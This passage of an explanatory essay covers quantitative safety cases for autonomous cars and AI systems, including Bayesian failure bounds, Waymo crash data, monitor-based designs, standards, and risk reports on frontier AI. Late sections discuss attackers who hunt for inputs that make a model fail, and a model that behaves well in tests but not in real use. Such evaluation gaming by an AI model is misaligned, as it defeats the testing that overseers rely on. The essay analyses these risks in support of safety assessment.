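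However, the published figures seem too high for the stated beliefs. Without any winter evidence, the basic formula of conservative Bayesian inference gives 82.7% after 200 summer scenarios, not 84.4%. If the assessor puts the full 10% doubt on the car that fails only in summer, the three stated beliefs still allow a prior that gives 84.7% after 1,000 winter scenarios. After 10,000, the same prior gives only 76%, which is lower than the original 80%. Confidence falls because the worst-case good car fails once in 10,000 winter scenarios, so a very long run of winter scenarios without failure becomes evidence against it. An operator who can rule out cars that fail only in summer would avoid this decline, but that needs evidence about summer driving.

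### What a large robotaxi fleet has shown

In 2023, Koopman objected to companies that cited five million miles of testing, because proving that a vehicle saves lives takes more than 100 million. Waymo says its robotaxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The total had been just over 220 million three months earlier, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have reached about 360 million by early December. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, so the fleet was still busy in the autumn.

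Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. Up to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction is 55 fewer crashes, so Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. With 3 crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, less than a seventh of the human figure, so chance cannot explain the difference if the comparison is fair.

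An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), so an assessor should be cautious about applying the overall record to a new city. The cars also drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

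Total crashes can rise even as the rate per mile falls. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell. A regulator who limits the chance of any mishap in the next year would have to tighten the requirement per mile as the fleet expands.

The fleet's mileage is also close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation for deaths. But RAND's figure applies to one unchanged system with no deaths, whereas Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and its headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

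Suppose each version drives for four weeks, or about 16 million miles. If it has no serious crash in that time, the zero-failure rule bounds its serious-crash rate at 19 per 100 million miles, just below the human benchmark of about 21. The bound for deaths is the same, but that is 17 times the human rate. To show from its own record alone that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, a version would have to drive for 69 weeks without an update or a death.

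A bad update could also go unnoticed. At the average rate so far, a version would have about 0.2 serious crashes in four weeks. If an update made serious crashes five times as frequent, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in that time.

The record therefore gives strong evidence that the versions used so far had, on average, far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. To apply it to the current version, Waymo needs reason to believe that its updates rarely make the cars less safe. The quickest check is the rate of less serious crashes. The published figures imply about 11 injury crashes in four weeks, so if an update doubled the rate, the increase would usually show before the next version replaced it. But an update can also introduce a rare fault that causes a fatal crash without changing the rate of ordinary crashes.

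## How do these bounds enter the safety case of an AI-enabled system?

Before a regulator can decide whether a car may drive, its developers have to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test mileage, a proof about a monitor and a belief that updates do no harm. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a top claim, such as a limit on the crash rate, and divides it into sub-claims until evidence directly supports each one.

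*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) describes three ways for a probability to enter a safety case. It can be part of a claim, such as "at most one crash in ten million miles". It can express confidence in the claim, just as people might have 95% confidence in a forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20. Or it can come indirectly from a standard, if developers show that they followed it and the people who wrote it have already decided how much rigour suits the risk. A bound on a failure rate is part of the claim, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) provides the confidence in it.

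According to *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), industrial safety cases use quantitative arguments for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars in one city. The primary is a learned driving system, and the monitor has its own radar and uses simple rules to brake when a collision is close. The top claim is that the cars cause at most 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per mile, about half the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison. The figures in this example are invented.

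The bound for monitored systems joins the parts. As before, f is the primary's rate of dangerous failures, here per mile, v the share of them that the monitor's rules miss or detect too late, and M₁ the rate of failures from shared equipment. If the monitor itself has no faults, then

crash rate ≤ M₁ + f × v.

With M₁ at 10⁻⁸, f at 10⁻⁶ and v at 5%, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁸, slightly better than the top claim requires. The monitor's probability of imperfection is not in this sum because it enters the safety case as doubt about a separate sub-claim.

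| Sub-claim | Evidence | Measured or judged | Confidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f is at most 10⁻⁶ per mile | 2.7 million miles with safety drivers and no dangerous failure; 90% prior confidence in 10⁻⁷ | Mileage measured, prior judged | 99% | Testers overlooked a failure that a driver prevented |
| The monitor detects every violation of its rules | Machine-checked proof, tests on the real hardware | Judged | 99% | The proof does not match the hardware |
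| v is at most 5% | 38 simulated failures, all caught; 80% prior confidence in 1% | Count measured, prior and realism judged | 95% | Real failures differ from simulated ones |
| M₁ is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile | Component records, hazard analysis | Mostly judged | 99% | Nobody noticed a shared power supply |
| The tests resemble real use | Traffic recordings, limits on where the cars may drive, rules for updates | Judged | 98% | New roads, bad weather or a software update |

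The first confidence figure comes from the CBI formula. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 99 to 1, so the odds must increase by a factor of 11, which takes 2.7 million failure-free miles. The same method gives 95% confidence in v after 38 failures.

Engineers measured only the mileage and the number of failures the monitor caught. Those failures came from a simulator, because the test drives produced none. The evidence therefore cannot show whether the monitor would catch this primary's real failures.

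Testing the whole car to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per mile would take 30 million miles under the zero-failure rule. The component-by-component argument requires less than a tenth of that distance, but it relies on judgements that the whole-car test would not require.

Choosing the top claim also takes judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote Herbert Diess, then Volkswagen's chief executive, who thought the public would not accept cars that were only ten times safer than human drivers. They consider a target of 100 or even 1,000 times safer to be widely accepted. A hundred times safer than the human benchmark would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ serious crashes per mile. In the example, M₁ alone is five times higher than that, so improving the primary or the monitor could not support the claim.

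### How doubts add up

The top claim follows only if all five sub-claims are true. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, has two rules for combining the confidence in them. The product rule multiplies the five confidence levels, which gives 90.3%. The "sum of doubts" rule adds the five doubts, 1% + 1% + 5% + 1% + 2%, and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives 90%.

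Only the product rule assumes independent sub-claims, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do. Adding the doubts about the sub-claims is safe however the sub-claims are linked, as it is with the doubts about two channels. In the example, the confidence that all five sub-claims are true is at least 90% and at most 95%, which is the confidence in the weakest sub-claim. The product is too high if mistakes in the sub-claims tend to occur separately.

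Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a published safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment's claim is that the developer could detect a new type of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more days and take the model offline within one more day. The fragment has seven components that need a confidence figure. With illustrative figures, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three steps, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the fragment and the sum of doubts gave zero. Each component would need about 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%.

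They expect this to be extremely difficult, and the whole safety case is much larger than the fragment. If the doubts are summed, an argument with a hundred equally doubtful components would need 99.95% confidence in each to guarantee 95% overall.

The three steps also depend on each other. They may share a budget and a team, and the decision to take a model offline relies on what the monitoring finds. If the same shortage of staff would make all three steps fail, the doubts about them overlap. Adding those doubts then overstates the total, which errs on the safe side. But when a safety case offers two separate arguments for the same claim, ignoring dependence can understate the doubt, because both arguments can be wrong for the same reason.

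Both rules make a thorough argument look worse than a careless one, because each extra sub-claim adds doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the result to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. A better remedy would be to include in each argument the claim that nothing important is missing, which would be very doubtful for the careless one.

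A single confidence figure also doesn't show how much harm each false claim could do. If either claim about the monitor is false but the rest hold, the car is no worse than the primary alone, which has a crash rate of about 10⁻⁶. The doubt in these two claims is 6%, which adds 6 × 10⁻⁸ to the expected crash rate. The doubt in the other three claims is 4%, and if one of them is false, nothing in the table limits the rate. Suppose a backup claim that is certain to be true limits it to 10⁻⁵. The 4% then adds at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the expected rate could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the human benchmark. The company would therefore gain more from better evidence that its tests resemble real use than from a better proof of the monitor.

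*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. Investigators have instead traced failures to the requirements themselves. For example, the requirements for the Boeing 737 MAX did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

### What the automotive standards ask for

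ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic equipment. Developers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily people can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. For level D, the most demanding, the standard gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations of a safety goal per hour from random hardware failures. It sets no such target for software faults, but requires particular development and testing methods.

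ISO 26262 also lets developers divide a level D requirement between two redundant elements, for example at level B each. They must show by analysis that the elements are sufficiently independent, but the standard does not require them to calculate a joint failure probability. Its rules for equipment with a long service record are the closest to these bounds. At level D, they require a rate of relevant incidents below 10⁻⁹ per hour at 70% confidence, which takes 1.2 billion incident-free hours. This is the zero-failure rule with a lower confidence level, since −ln 0.3 is about 1.2.

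A car can also be dangerous when nothing malfunctions, for instance when glare hides a pedestrian from a working camera. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They choose their own acceptance criterion and derive test targets from it. In the example, the criterion could be 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per mile, and the 2.7 million miles could be one of the test targets.

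ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements both standards for AI components. It calls for safety requirements for the component, controls on its data and training, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product, lists many topics the case must address, and calls for developers to keep checking the case's claims against operational data. It does not set a maximum crash rate.

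None of the four requires conservative Bayesian inference or the product bound, but ISO 21448 and UL 4600 allow them as evidence. The developer would still have to convince an assessor that the prior beliefs are reasonable.

### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby would probably object to the credit the example gives the learned primary. Their "dependability perspective" requires near-complete understanding of every component on which safety depends, and they consider this infeasible for machine-learned components. They would therefore trust those components as little as possible and base the safety case on simpler, conventionally engineered guards (their term for monitors). Others try to assure the learned components themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness perspective" and accept that most real systems will need some of both.

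They also warn that CBI may not be usable for learned components, because the usual assurance methods cannot supply the prior confidence it needs. In the example, reducing the prior confidence in the primary from 90% to 10% would increase the required test distance from 2.7 to 7.5 million miles. With less prior confidence, the claim therefore needs more testing, but it is ruled out only if the assessor cannot justify any prior confidence at all.

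A guard can be highly assured if it does not need AI to understand its surroundings. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can then check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over. Bloomfield and Rushby think such guards can be strong enough to count as possibly perfect, which allows the product bound to be used.

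A car's guard needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the primary's learned perception, neither the primary nor the guard will detect a pedestrian whom that perception misses, even if the guard's rules have been proved correct. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore class this design as unassured. They also class a design as unassured if the guard has its own learned perception but nothing compares it with the primary's, because the guard's perception could be the faulty one.

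Detecting an object is also not enough. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

A simple braking guard with its own radar does not rely on learned perception, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side collisions at junctions. If a fifth of the primary's dangerous failures led to side collisions, v would be at least 20% and the bound in the example would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about the same as the human benchmark.

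Crude guards also intervene too often. Suppose the primary correctly classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a learned safety layer between the primary and the guard, which might change lanes early enough that the guard never has to act. Nuclear plants similarly have a limitation system that intervenes before the emergency shutdown. The learned layer needs only modest evidence because the safety case uses it to argue that emergency braking will be rare, not that the car is safe.

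They also suggest fitting several guards, each for narrow conditions such as dense traffic or fast roads, and an assured detector to select the right one. This could reduce v, but the detector would need its own sub-claim. The learned layer helps less because, although it can make harsh braking rare, the safety case still has a gap if no assured guard can detect a car approaching from the side.

### Tasks without a simple property to guard

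A drone has a permitted airspace and a car has a stopping distance, but an assistant that answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks has no comparable limit for a guard to check. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and what they will do with it, so a guard would need nearly as much understanding as the model it checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby largely concede this. A guard that enforced general ethical rules would need AI to interpret each situation, so it could be only weakly assured. They are also wary of training a model to follow written principles with a second AI as the judge. They find this method rather effective, but say it gives no strong reason to expect it to work in a new case.

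Some of their pessimism comes from the dated view that language models have no model of the world and only continue text. The argument for guards does not depend on that view, because a more capable model is no easier to specify completely.

The objection is weaker when the result of a task can be checked. If a model produces a schedule, a design or a formal specification, a conventional tool may be able to test it, and how the model produced it then does not matter. Developers can also limit an agent's actions instead of judging its intentions, for example by capping how much money it can spend. Engineers could state such a limit precisely and verify the guard that enforces it. Any harm the agent can do within the limits would count towards v.

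### Layered agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for language-model agents. In their example, a care robot must visit several residents, offer them water and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer checks whether the plan follows the instructions and the rules. The second checks whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks a visit if a clinical procedure has closed the room. The third controls speed and force while the robot moves. They argue that no single check can do all three jobs, because the information needed for each becomes available at a different time.

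All three layers have to work, so a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one as a redundant channel could. If each layer fails with probability 1%, the sum of doubts is 3%, and the system is safe with probability at least 97%. If the layers always fail together, this probability rises to 99%. Common failures therefore make this system safer, whereas they would remove the benefit of the second channel in a one-out-of-two system.

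Bensalem and colleagues try to raise the 97% bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. The result is too high if all three layers can fail at once. When they always fail together, the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1%, or 100%, although the true figure is 99%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs always gives a safe bound, which is 99% here. The mistake matters because one language model may serve several layers, which makes a failure of all three more likely.

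They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the probabilities. Each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so the steps are not independent tests. If the developer replaces the underlying model, all the estimates must be redone.

### Updating estimates during use

A single failure estimate also hides dangerous conditions, so Herd and colleagues divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. A Bayesian calculation updates the estimates as results arrive from operation. If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, it divides each result among the possible ones.

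The method was tested on a widely used object detector and a public set of driving images. Overall, the detector found 65% of the people, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. If those 22 cases were independent, the true share could be as low as 9% at the 95% confidence level. These cases barely affect the overall figure because it covers almost 25,000.

For the car in the example, separate records of this kind could show when the sub-claim about realistic tests is starting to fail. But the estimates are not conservative. The data contained only one case of a truck in fog at night. The detector missed it, yet the method estimated a success rate of 33%, most of which comes from the assumed prior. A hard situation also looks safer if the system mistakenly assigns it results from easy conditions. To get a bound, an assessor would have to apply the worst-case calculation within each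 situation and add the doubt about which situation applies.

### Do the bounds carry over to general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose model has no fixed operational profile, so a single probability of failure on demand (pfd) for it has no clear meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that safety belongs to a whole system in its environment. For this reason, American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself. The developer of a general-purpose model usually does not know which systems will include it.

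Not knowing the profile weakens the bound by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a developer sorts possible uses into 1,000 types and runs 3,000 failure-free tests of each. If the three million tests followed the real profile, they would support a pfd bound of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. If any one type might come to dominate, they support a bound of only 10⁻³. They support no bound for uses the developer did not think of.

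*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that evaluators often have no stable standard for correct answers. A company that builds on another company's model may also find that the supplier has changed it without notice, so the company's test record applies to an earlier version of the system.

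Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose the demands. Even if they could only make random attempts, 10,000 independent attempts against a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would succeed at least once with probability 63%. Attackers who search for weaknesses are more likely to succeed. If they can find demands on which the primary fails, its pfd p is effectively 1 in the product bound, C + (1 − C) × p × q. The bound is then about C + q, with no reduction from the primary.

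The probability q that a guard is imperfect does not depend on the profile, since a guard without faults has none for an attacker to find. This is a good reason to put simple, verifiable limits around a model. A learned guard gets no credit from this argument, however well it scores on random tests, because its q is 1.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model is safe enough, and assigns 5% to its being unsafe in ways that tests can reveal and 5% to its behaving well in every test but not in real use. Failure-free tests can rule out the first unsafe case but not the second, so confidence cannot rise above 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. Doubt about whether the tests are independent sets the same kind of ceiling. More tests cannot raise it, but other evidence might, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use or an analysis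 of its internal workings.

Prior confidence is also hard to justify for such models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises recent safety cases for advanced AI for arguing mostly from tests of the finished model. Aircraft are safe to deploy because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not just because the aircraft did not crash in tests. In CBI, evidence of such risk reduction would support the prior, so a developer who can offer only final tests has little basis for one.

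### Risk reports without numbers

Developers of the most advanced models mostly describe risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they do have such misalignment, the report considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

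The last two statements have the structure of a primary with a monitor. The chance of uncontained misalignment is the chance of misalignment multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which gives 5% × 40% = 2%. Another might choose 1% and 80%, which gives 1% × 20% = 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of ten.

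METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

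Their reason matters because an argument from limited capabilities becomes weaker as models improve. A developer who can no longer make that argument needs evidence for the safeguards instead. If the assessment is only one word, readers can't tell how much of it would still hold without that argument.

Verbal thresholds cause similar disagreements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

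But the use of safeguards has progressed. In December 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or defence in depth in the company and government frameworks they examined. Anthropic's 2026 report has sections on monitoring, isolated environments and classifiers that block actions.

### Useful numbers and false precision

A numerical bound makes a safety argument easier to criticise. In the car example, anyone can see that the 5% for v rests on 38 simulated failures, replace it with 20%, and find that the top claim no longer holds. The calculation also shows which evidence would help most. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. A bound stated with its assumptions would be such a claim.

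But a calculation can also make guesses look like measurements. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate how likely various doubts about the cyber safety case were to be justified. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong, especially since language models often share the same errors. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so little evidence would support a precise probability for that risk.

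Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to check first that the argument is logically sound, and to use overall confidence figures mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues found it very difficult to obtain credible figures, although working towards them improved the safety case.

The numbers seem useful for the car, provided that the safety case marks which ones rest on judgement and shows how changing them would affect the result. For a general-purpose model, a single probability of catastrophe would be false precision at present. Developers could still give numbers for the parts of the argument they can test, such as how many deliberately unsafe actions their monitoring missed in a test. For the rest, they could give conditional results, for example that a risk limit of 0.1% requires the safeguards to stop 98% of harmful attempts if the chance of misalignment is 5%. An outside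 reviewer could then dispute the 5% or ask for the evidence behind the 98%.
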